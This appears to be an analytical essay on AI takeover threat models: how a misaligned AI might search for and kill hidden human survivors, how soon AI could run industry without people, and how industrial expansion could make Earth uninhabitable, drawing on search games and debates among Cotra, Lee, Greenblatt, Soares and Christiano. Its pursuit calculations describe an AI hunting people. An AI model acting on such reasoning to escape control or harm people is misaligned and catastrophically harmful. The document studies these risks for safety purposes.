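The factor of two applies to a single hider, but a pursuer has to find every group. *An Introduction to Search Games* (Lidbetter, 2022) gives a formula for the average number of boxes a searcher must open to find several hidden objects. With 99 equal boxes and both sides playing well, finding one object takes an average of 50 boxes, but finding nine takes 90. If there are many groups and they stay where they are, the pursuer therefore needs nearly a full sweep to find them all.

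Moving groups take much longer to find. If each group is as hard to find as under random search, independently of the others, finding the first of *k* groups takes on average 1/*k* of the time needed to cover the whole area once. The next takes another 1/(*k* − 1) of that time, and so on until the last, which takes another full coverage. The table applies this to the hypothetical force of 10,000 machines that can cover the world's land in 12 days, again assuming that they detect everyone within their sweep width.

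| Groups to find | Average time if all stay still | Average time if all move well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 10 | 11 days | 36 days |
| 100 | 12 days | 64 days |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 122 days |

Good search routes give a pursuer a tenfold advantage when it is looking for 10,000 groups that stay still, but almost no advantage if the groups move well. To gain an advantage over moving groups, the pursuer needs more or faster machines, better sensors, or knowledge that narrows the search area.

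Knowledge can greatly shorten even a simple search. If someone has to find an object on a straight road without knowing its distance or direction, the best fixed plan is to walk a short way in one direction, then turn back and go twice as far in the other, doubling the distance with each turn. *Searching in Euclidean Spaces with Predictions* notes that this can mean walking nine times the object's distance. If the searcher knows the distance but not the direction, the worst case is three times the distance.

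### Whether moving is worth it

Gal's result depends on several assumptions that real survivors would not meet. It also requires *r* to be small compared with the region, a condition the Earth easily meets. The region can have many shapes. *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) credits Gal with solving the game for a rectangle and Fitzgerald with extending the solution to any convex area and to finite unions of these.

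A bigger problem is that the princess can move more freely than survivors could. If 10,000 machines divide the land equally, each has a patch about 122 km across. Two random points in a patch are about 64 km apart on average, so a group walking 20 km a day would need about three days to get from one to the other. Even if it walked every day of a 12-day sweep, it could make only about four such moves.

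In the game, the princess is also equally easy to detect whether she moves or not. Real people are usually easier to see when they move, and they leave tracks. Moving well doubles the average time to capture in the game, so a single group gains time on average only if moving less than doubles its sweep width. A group that the sensors miss on most passes also has little to gain from moving, because a systematic search for such a group is barely better than a random one.

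But staying in one place is also risky, because paths, waste and cut trees accumulate. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) describes a model by Owen and McCormick in which a fugitive becomes more likely to be reported the longer he stays in one position. The survivors may have no neighbours to report them, but a pursuer could notice these changes by comparing satellite images from different months.

A pursuer could also catch moving survivors by waiting for them. In another model that Hohzaki describes, the searcher chooses between searching part of the region and lying in ambush. It catches the evader if he stays in the part being searched, or if he moves during an ambush. Neither always moving nor always staying is safe, so the evader has to move at unpredictable times, which is hard for people who need water every day.

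Unlike the princess, survivors might be able to hear or see a machine coming. Gal notes that the narrow-rectangle strategy would work poorly against a hider who learns the searcher's position from time to time. A different strategy, by Lalley and Robbins, copes with such a hider in a convex region by having the searcher travel in straight lines and turn in a random direction at each boundary. A warning could still give people time to get under a roof, which would reduce the machine's sweep width whatever route it took.

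### Food, fire and company

People hide best when they do very little, but they can't live that way for long. A person gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, while a cooking fire gives off thousands and produces smoke. In a cold climate, people need fires for months at a time, and the cold ground makes the heat easier to detect.

Farming is even harder to conceal. If each person needs half a hectare of crops, a group of 50 needs 25 hectares, the area of a square 500 metres across. These fields would fill nearly three million pixels in the sharpest commercial satellite images, compared with about two for a person. The group could scatter its crops among trees, but the crops would get less light and take more work to tend.

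Groups with stored food can put off farming, but they become easier to find once they start. In the example of 100 groups with a sweep width of 10 metres, the 10,000 machines took about 16 years to reduce the expected number of undiscovered groups to one. Suppose instead that the groups have food for three years and then must start farming, which raises their sweep width to 1 km. About 41 groups would still be undiscovered when the food ran out, and the same machines and sensors would reduce these to an expected one in another 46 days. The search would take a little over three years instead of 16.

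Survivors also need enough people to have children, but larger groups are easier to find because they use more food and fuel. Suppose a group of 500 has a 1 in 1,100 chance of escaping a search, and a group of 50 is a tenth as detectable. If the 500 people split into ten groups of 50, each group has about a 50% chance of escaping, and the chance that the pursuer finds all ten is about 1 in 1,000.

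However, each group may be too small to last, and people looking for partners elsewhere would have to travel or send messages. The calculation also assumes that finding one group reveals nothing about the others. If the groups planned their separation together, a single map or prisoner could reveal where all ten are.

People can accept the drawbacks of hiding only if they know that something is hunting them. After a sudden pandemic, survivors might reasonably think the disease was the only danger. They would light signal fires, call for help on the radio and travel to towns to look for others. These actions would help a pursuer find them as much as they would help rescuers.

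Building permits, property sales, satellite images and phone location histories from before the catastrophe could show where some people had built shelters or owned remote cabins. A pursuer with access to these records could search the most likely places first. The records would be less useful for finding people who had improvised a refuge after the catastrophe or had always lived somewhere undocumented. The pursuer might also lose access to many of the records if the data centres holding them lost power.

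### Three long evasions

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer, went into the mountains of Lubang in the Philippines with three other soldiers in 1945. He surrendered in March 1974, more than 28 years after the end of the war. The island is less than 30 km long, and villagers lived on it throughout.

Onoda was hard to catch, but people knew he was there. His group stole rice and cattle, fought with police, and allegedly killed up to 30 civilians. One of the four soldiers left in 1949 and surrendered the next year. An army unit on a training exercise met the others by accident in 1954 and killed one. The group regularly burned villagers' rice to signal to Japanese forces that they were still active, and police killed another soldier during one of these raids in 1972.

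The authorities tried to draw Onoda out with leaflets, broadcasts and family photographs, but he dismissed them all as tricks. Someone who distrusts every message is hard to lure out. But in February 1974 Norio Suzuki, a Japanese traveller who wanted to meet him, found him after four days of searching. Onoda's long evasion is therefore poor evidence that he could have escaped a patient, well-equipped pursuer for nearly 28 years.

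The Lykov family stayed hidden for even longer. Karp Lykov belonged to the Old Believers, a persecuted Russian religious community. In 1936 he fled into the Siberian forest with his wife and two children after a Soviet patrol shot his brother. The couple had two more children there. In 1961 a June snowfall destroyed their crops, and Lykov's wife starved to death.

In 1978 a helicopter pilot looking for somewhere to land a team of geologists noticed what looked like a garden on a mountainside some 250 km from the nearest settlement. It belonged to a family that had avoided the outside world for 42 years, mainly because hardly anyone was looking for them. The pilot wasn't looking for them either, but the crops they depended on were visible from the air. None of the four children ever had children of their own, and a single family is far too small to continue the species.

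Eric Rudolph, who bombed the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta and several other targets, evaded capture for more than five years. He disappeared into the mountains of western North Carolina in January 1998. The FBI offered a $1 million reward, and at its height the hunt involved about 200 agents, as well as dogs and helicopters with thermal cameras. In May 2003 a police officer on night patrol in the small town of Murphy found him behind a supermarket, where he had been looking for food in the bins.

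A rough calculation suggests that a thorough search would have found Rudolph in far less than the five years he stayed free. The Nantahala National Forest, where much of the search took place, covers about 2,150 km². If 200 people had each walked 2 km an hour for eight hours a day, with a sweep width of 20 metres, they would have swept an area equal to the whole forest every 34 days. After a year, the random-search formula would give Rudolph about a 1 in 50,000 chance of still being free. The agents did not search this way, and much of their work was following up leads. His escape is therefore better evidence that people search very little of a forest than that someone can hide from a thorough sweep.

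Onoda and Rudolph also depended on the society they were hiding from. Onoda took food from villagers, and Rudolph took it from gardens, grain stores and supermarket bins. After a global catastrophe, survivors might find large stocks of abandoned food, but these would spoil or run out, and a pursuer could easily predict that survivors would go to them.

Famous evasions are also a biased sample. Most Japanese soldiers on Lubang died or surrendered soon after the Americans landed, and most fugitives are caught well within five years. But the record omits anyone who hid until they died and whose remains nobody found, which biases it in the other direction.

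## Reaching survivors and continuing for years

A pursuer that knows where people are still has to reach each group and overcome whatever protects it. It may have to keep doing so for decades after the people who ran the factories and power stations that made and powered its machines have died.

### From finding people to reaching them

Survivors far from the nearest machine have more time to escape. Suppose a satellite spots a group when the nearest machine is two days away, and the group immediately starts walking 20 km a day in an unknown direction. When the machine arrives, the group could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 km². If the machine travels at 50 km/h with a sweep width of 1 km, a random search has only a 38% chance of ever finding the group again, because the circle grows faster than the machine can search it. Ten machines arriving after two days would have a 99% chance,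 and a single machine arriving after one day would have a 62% chance. The example favours the survivors because it assumes they know the satellite has seen them and can keep walking indefinitely.

People in a deep mine or a sealed bunker may not need to hide, because a pursuer could know where every entrance is and still have no machine that could get through one. Machines that survey land from the air are light and fast, but any machine that could break into a well-built shelter would probably be heavy, slow and scarce.

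Instead of forcing its way into a refuge that relies on stored supplies, a pursuer could wait for them to run out, as long as it could keep watch until then. A shelter with five years of food protects its occupants for five years at most, and less if their air, water or power fails first. A nuclear submarine makes its own air and water but usually carries only about three months of food.

Some survivors could also fight back. If each group destroyed five machines before it died, the pursuer would lose 5,000 machines killing 1,000 groups, half of the hypothetical force of 10,000 in the earlier examples. Today a factory could replace them, but after a collapse the pursuer might not have a factory.

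### Removal against births

Over several years, survivors have children as well as dying. Suppose *N*₀ people are alive at the start, births exceed ordinary deaths by a rate of *r* per year, and the pursuer kills people at a rate of *h* per year. The number alive after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ exp((*r* − *h*)*t*)

If *h* is greater than *r*, the population falls to one person after ln(*N*₀)/(*h* − *r*) years. If *h* is less than *r*, the population grows despite the killing, so the effort fails. The table starts from 800,000 people, about the number left if 99.99% of humanity has died, and assumes *r* is 2% a year.

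| Removal rate *h* | Years until 5,000 people remain | Years until one person remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year or less | never | never |
| 3% a year | 510 | 1,360 |
| 5% a year | 170 | 450 |
| 20% a year | 28 | 76 |
| 100% a year | 5 | 14 |

(The rates are continuous, so a removal rate of 100% a year kills about 63% of people in the first year, not all of them.)

These are the times until the expected population falls to one. The pursuer would need about another 26 years at a removal rate of 20%, or about five at 100%, to have a 99% chance that nobody is left.

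A growth rate of 2% is plausible but probably optimistic. World population growth peaked slightly above that in the 1960s. The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, grew by about 4% a year between 1880 and 1950, but they had land, peace and some medicine. People in hiding might not replace themselves, in which case they would die out even without a pursuer. Births matter little if the pursuit is fast. At a removal rate of 100%, they add only about three months to the 14 years.

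The pursuer does not have to work continuously. At a removal rate of 20% while its machines are running, it could stop the population growing by running them a tenth of the time. If it broke down completely for ten years, the survivors would increase by 22%, and it could undo that in about 13 months. A long pause would help the survivors more by giving them time to move, store food and work out what the machines could detect than by letting their numbers grow.

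### Why the last people cost the most

Suppose 10,000 machines kill 20% of the remaining people each year. With 800,000 people alive, they kill 160,000 a year, or 16 per machine. With 800 alive, they kill 160 a year, so each death takes about 62 machine-years. With eight alive, each death takes 6,250 machine-years. The machines are as effective as before, but they are searching the same area for far fewer people.

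In practice, the removal rate would fall too, because the pursuer would reach the easiest people first. Suppose the rate is 100% a year for 99% of the survivors and 5% for the others, who are better hidden or protected. The average rate is about 99% a year at first, and at that rate the pursuit would take 14 years. But after ten years, about 44 of the people who are easier to reach and about 5,900 of the others are still alive, and the average rate has fallen below 6%. The pursuer needs about 300 years to reduce the harder group to one person.

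If the rate for the harder group were 1% instead of 5%, the group would never die out. It would double every 69 years until its refuges were full. People who moved elsewhere might be easier to find, but those who stayed could persist. In the standard logistic model, where growth slows in proportion to crowding, a population with *r* at 2% and *h* at 1% settles at half the number its refuge can support. To cause extinction, a pursuer therefore has to kill people faster than they reproduce in every refuge that can sustain a population, not just on average.

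Conservationists faced a milder version of this problem on Santiago Island in the Galápagos, where they removed more than 79,000 feral goats in less than four and a half years at a cost of about $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats cost about $2,000 each to remove, compared with roughly $50 each for the others. Checking that none remained cost nearly another $500,000. The hunters succeeded, but they had fuel and staff from outside, and the island covers only about 585 km².

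An AI might stop killing survivors as the effort required grows if it is only trying to prevent them from building a rival AI, but not if it aims at extinction for its own sake.

### If nobody replaces the machines

The times above assume that the pursuer's machines never wear out. If they fail at a constant rate and nothing replaces them, the removal rate falls as their number shrinks. The next table again starts from 800,000 people growing at 2% a year.

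| Removal rate at the start | No machines fail | 5% of machines fail per year | 10% of machines fail per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | One person left after 76 years | Low of 55,000 people after 46 years | Low of 210,000 people after 23 years |
| 100% a year | One person left after 14 years | One person left after 24 years | Low of 97 people after 39 years |

After each low point, births exceed killings and the population recovers, although 97 people scattered over the world could easily die out anyway. With a failure rate of 10% a year, the original machines can do only the equivalent of ten years' work at full strength, however long they run. At a removal rate of 100%, reducing the population from 800,000 to one takes nearly 14 years of work at full strength.

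A fast pursuer with durable machines could therefore kill the survivors without any industry, while a slow one would need to keep making parts. This complicates a claim by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR. She argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, because otherwise they would be destroying themselves too. That is a good reason for an AI to wait if it needs to keep operating to achieve its goals, but an AI could still physically kill everyone and then break down.

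### An industrial base without people

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the infrastructure they run on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their power stations, buildings and chips. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. Over longer periods, they would have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own industry and hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

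A pursuer could manage with less, because it would not need to grow indefinitely. But to continue for decades, it would still need electricity, working chips, vehicles, spare parts and the materials to make them, and robots that could repair the equipment and each other. It would also need to plan over many years and keep the same aim throughout. At the start of 2026, Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not survive and grow without people.

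**Long-running agents.** Planning has advanced the furthest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach about 20 years of human work after ten more doublings, or three years.

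The trend is better established than the current level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Agents do much worse in everyday work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. According to the extrapolation, agents could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability as of September, a length 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but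 failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

These lengths measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. A pursuer could also retry failed tasks, so a 50% failure rate need not end a project. Judgement may be a more serious weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that training by trial and error works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A search for the last survivors would also give slow and ambiguous feedback.

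**Robots.** Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most do a narrow task in a fixed place, and people supply and repair them. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* includes an account of a mostly automated production line that ran for six hours or more at a time without human help, although some parts of the line needed frequent attention.

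Humanoid robots could in principle take over more of the remaining work, but few do so yet. Companies sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them for research or for collecting training data (Tuoi Tre News, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Carmakers, among the main early users, were testing fewer than 100 per plant. Production is growing quickly. Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026), and a Counterpoint Research count on HumanoidMegaHub passed 38,000 by the end of September, though the counts may not cover the same kinds of robot. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where the work does little to prepare robots for repairing a power station.

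The number of working robots depends as much on how long each one lasts as on how many are built. To keep 10 million working, manufacturers would have to build a million a year if each robot lasted ten years, but 520 million a year if each lasted a week.

**Vehicles and drones.** In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Lee points out that the driverless taxi company Waymo has working technology but will need years to expand. He also visited a company whose small pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, perhaps partly because people had to maintain them. Both kinds of vehicle were designed for maintained streets, and after a collapse many roads would be blocked or damaged.

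Drones don't need roads, but small battery-powered ones usually fly for less than an hour. A worldwide search would need a dense network of charging points, or larger aircraft with fuel and runways. Docking stations can already recharge some drones automatically, but people still replace the drones' worn batteries and rotors.

**Chips and power.** Chip production would be very hard to restart without its workers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Much of the knowledge is tacit, such as which settings prevent a fault on a particular machine. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that even with the workers alive, companies cannot quickly approve alternative suppliers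 or manufacturing routes.

Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this tacit knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. But experiments would be riskier after a collapse, because a mistake could destroy a machine that nobody could replace.

But a pursuer might not need new chips for a long time. If it took over the world's existing chips, needed only 1% of them, and lost 10% a year to failures, it would have enough for more than 40 years. Electricity could run short much sooner. Coal power stations typically hold weeks of fuel, and gas power stations depend on a continuous supply. Solar panels need no fuel, but the inverters that convert their output often fail within 10 to 15 years. A pursuer with capable repair robots could salvage parts from abandoned solar farms, so its electricity supply would again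 depend on its robots.

### How soon could AI do without people?

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what limits robots. Cotra thinks their control software limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee thinks their hands are too crude and their bodies too expensive, fragile and hard to repair. Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot to do everything. The remaining work is spread around the world, so if a part depends on a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machinery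 jams.

The robot figures for 2026 fit both views, since companies are building many more humanoids but aren't yet getting much productive work from them. Cotra also mentions a route without ordinary robots, in which a superintelligent AI develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some route but thinks it could take decades.

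An AI that still needed human labor could direct workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra's rough guess is that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She suggests that a more automated economy might need only thousands, but Lee thinks that is far too low. An AI pursuing survivors would not need the whole economy that supports today's AI, so it might need fewer workers. It could not kill those workers until it had replaced them, but it would know where they were.

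### Keeping the same aim

A 76-year pursuit would last longer than artificial intelligence had existed as a research field by 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki list persistence among the conditions for an AI to threaten humanity's existence on its own. For a pursuit, persistence means that both the machines and the aim have to last.

Computers can copy a program exactly and check the copy for errors, so an AI that never changed could keep its aim indefinitely. But an AI pursuing survivors would have to learn, and copies working in different places might come to different conclusions about what to do or whether they had already succeeded. If the AI built improved successors, it would also have to give them the goals it intended, which its own developers had failed to do. Suppose it built a successor every two years, and each had a 98% chance of keeping the aim. The aim would have an 87% chance of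 lasting through a 14-year pursuit, but only a 46% chance of lasting through a 76-year one.

Few of today's systems offer evidence on this point, because people choose their goals and check their results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

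### What if the AI has no deadline?

Most of these obstacles are temporary. An AI that had secure control of the world could spend decades building whatever it lacked before looking for the last survivors.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how such an AI might build so much. In the past, adding machines eventually stopped raising output because there were too few people to work with them. If AI and dextrous robots could do almost all skilled work, they could mine materials, make parts, and build more robots, factories, power stations and chips. Industry could then double many times without running short of labour. Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, a rough research note, describes the same feedback loop, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

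Waiting while its machines multiply would lengthen the pursuit only slightly. Suppose the pursuer starts with so few machines that its removal rate is only 0.1% a year, but their number doubles every two years. After 20 years it has about 1,000 times as many machines, and its removal rate is about 100% a year. Meanwhile, 800,000 survivors growing at 2% a year have become about 1.2 million. The extra people add about five months to a 14-year pursuit.

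The longer a pursuit lasts, the less likely survivors are to stay hidden. A group with a 99% chance of escaping notice each year has less than a 1% chance of escaping for 500 years. It can outlast the pursuer only by founding new groups faster than the pursuer destroys them, so the outcome again depends on how *r* compares with *h*.

However, extra time helps the AI only if it eventually finds a method that works in every refuge. Survivors could also use that time to rebuild, and rival AIs or accidents could disrupt the pursuit. An AI with secure control could presumably deal with these threats, but the argument then depends mostly on the assumption of secure control. Such an AI would also have no defensive reason to look for a few thousand people in hiding, because they could never threaten it. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that aims at extinction for its own sake.

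An AI's ability to keep operating after an attack would also depend on when it attacked. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can, because automation would be faster and cheaper. An AI that waited until then could take over a working industrial base that people had built for it. An AI that attacked earlier would have to repair a damaged industrial base after killing most of the people who knew how it worked.

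## How an AI could cause extinction without searching

An AI with secure control of the world might have no reason to look for a few thousand people in hiding, but it could still kill them. If it rebuilt the Earth's surface for its own purposes, people could die wherever they were, whether or not it knew they existed. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, this would be a habitat or ubiquity risk, even though an agent caused it.

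### Growth that makes the planet uninhabitable

AISafety.info argues in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* that people in remote places might survive an AI's nuclear or biological attack but not the industrial expansion that followed. A misaligned superintelligence in uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, with much shorter doubling times than people are used to. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and immunity slows a pandemic, but this growth might continue until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

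Long before that, the AI might cover the land with factories, power stations and data centres, whose waste heat would scorch the remaining land. It might capture all the Sun's light, or take planets apart for materials. It might cool its surroundings close to absolute zero, because computing is more efficient in the cold. An AI could not do all of these at once, but any one of them, taken far enough, would kill everyone.

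*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an industry could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines did all the work, including building more machines, physical output could double about once a year with the production methods of 2017. Without fossil fuels, it would double roughly every two years. The first doublings would be slower because few suitable robots exist yet. The estimate does not depend on new science, but it assumes AI that can do any work a person can, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to that.

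Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's total at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. By comparison, the planet absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. A warmer surface radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet warms until it gives off as much as it receives. With an average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), waste heat of *Q* watts per square metre causes a warming of

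Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Balbi and Lingam consider three thresholds of warming. Rapid warming of 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Warming of 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals because of heat stress. With 42 °C of warming, the planet could start to lose its water. The table shows how much industry would have to grow to cross each threshold, calculated with their formula.

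| Warming | Waste heat compared with today | Doublings needed | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if output doubles every two years | Time if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 510 times | 9 | 315 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | 1,050 times | 10 | 350 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | 4,300 times | 12 | 420 years | 24 years | 12 years |

Many people could survive 6 °C of warming, and some could survive 12 °C near the poles. But they would have little time to adapt, because only about three doublings separate the first threshold from the last.

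The formula is crude, but exponential growth makes the timing fairly insensitive to errors. If each unit of energy produced only a tenth as much heat, every threshold would come 3.3 doublings later. If a catastrophe had first reduced industry to a thousandth of its present size, the AI would need ten extra doublings. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) similarly puts the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away, or only about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence if it sets off explosive growth.

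Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, even covering the whole planet with perfectly absorbing panels would warm it by only about 27 °C. But crops could not grow under the panels. In a companion piece, *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder estimates that panels on all the world's land could support about 330 times today's energy use, which is between eight and nine doublings from today's level. Five doublings before panels covered all the land, they would cover only 3% of it. If output doubled every year, survivors would lose the other 97% in the next five years.

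People can wait in a shelter for the dust from an asteroid impact to settle. Here, conditions outside would get worse every year until growth stopped, and they would not recover while the industry kept running. A thousand separate groups of survivors would help very little, because they would all face the same conditions. The AI could cause this without intending to, unlike in the deliberate attack on the climate that RAND's researchers considered.

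### Would an AI need the Earth at all?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use both the Earth and the asteroids, as long as each supplied more energy than it took to exploit. It would not leave the Earth alone just because the planet is a tiny part of the solar system. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

Soares also suggests that an AI could burn living things for fuel. Working from memory, he estimates that a square metre of the biosphere holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and this energy could be extracted only once. In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the gain a rounding error. He thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible danger than burning the biosphere or enclosing the Sun.

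An AI with modest aims might use only a few gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that such an AI would be less profitable, so its developer or a competitor would build a more driven one. He adds that an AI with many goals would probably have at least one that it could always serve slightly better with more energy. The profit motive explains why companies would build AIs that work hard on difficult problems, but it is weaker evidence that such an AI would want unlimited growth once it no longer answered to a company.

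### How much of the risk involves hunting survivors?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, breaks down the risk by cause in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AIs take over, gaining effectively all power over human affairs, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all living people to die, on average. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

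| Cause of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate, given takeover | Would the AI have to find hidden survivors? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | No |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Only if it saw them as a threat |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | Probably, unless it made the planet uninhabitable |

The last column is inferred from the causes and is not part of Greenblatt's estimate. The three figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Hunting survivors matters most for the 4%, which is a sixth of the total. Even if every extinction during a takeover also involved a hunt, hunting would be involved in only three eighths of the total.

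Some of the 4% would not involve killing in the ordinary sense either, because Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds so much, without their informed consent, that they are effectively someone else. His "extinction" therefore includes some outcomes in which humans are still alive.

His definition also allows 300 years after the takeover. An industry that doubled every two years would pass all three heat thresholds in the first 24 years. If it grew 2% a year instead, it would double 8.6 times in 300 years, just short of the number needed for 6 °C of warming. The 76-year pursuit in the earlier example, in which machines killed survivors at a rate of 20% a year while births added 2%, would also fit within that period. Because the period is so long, a forecast could give a much lower probability of extinction by 2100 without contradicting Greenblatt's.

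The 15% depends mostly on whether the AI would care about people at all. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motivation to keep them alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that people are protected. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might care a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

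A commenter on the post puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% in the multiplication lowers the chance of protection from 68% to 12%. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt originally gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later edited the comment to lower the 50% to 20%.

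### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt thinks a small motivation could be enough for an AI to keep people alive, because it would give up so little by doing so. He estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, a later start would leave slightly fewer galaxies within the AI's reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually have.

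Christiano makes a similar argument, putting the share of resources needed at between a billionth and a trillionth. For humanity today, a trillionth of annual output is about $100. He points out that most human societies would spend far more than that on all kinds of goals, including protecting the environment and treating fictional characters well.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth's sunlight, but denies that this would protect people. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares letting that light through to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Being able to afford this gives Arnault no reason to pay. An AI that did want people to live would not need vast resources, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Five thousand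 survivors would need only half a megawatt.

Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy their sunlight. They would have to use the light to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with it. He gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for transport once their work was worth less than their feed.

An AI might still have other reasons to spare people. Its training could leave it with some concern for them, or another party could reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt suggests that aliens it met later might do so. He also mentions acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. These rewards are far more speculative than the estimate of the resources needed to spare people, and they would work only if the AI cared about what the other party offered.

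### The exchange between Soares and Christiano

Soares and Christiano both think an AI with no concern for people could kill them. Soares says his post explains only why such an AI would do so. Christiano considers this less likely than several other routes to extinction. He argues that sparing people would take so little from the AI that even a tiny preference for or against them would outweigh the value of their resources. He therefore thinks the important question is whether the AI would have such a preference, which Soares's post mostly doesn't address.

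Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly about humans, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but it might then replace people with a version it liked better. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, with many ways for it to end up caring about the civilisation that created it. He can see an argument that the chance of some concern is as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

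Today's language models often appear to care about people, and a commenter asks why this is not evidence against Soares's view. Soares replies that a model's ability to predict how a caring person would sound is little evidence of whether it cares. The commenter answers that further training makes models favour some kinds of text over others, and that this amounts to valuing those kinds of text. This is some evidence that training can instil concern for people, but not that the concern would survive in a much more capable system that had already turned against its developers.

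Soares worries that people might build a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman replies in the same discussion that guarding people would take few resources, since several AI guards per person would not use much energy compared with that person's own body. If he is right, an AI with secure control would not need to kill people for its own safety, though a weaker one still might.

### When slight concern is not enough

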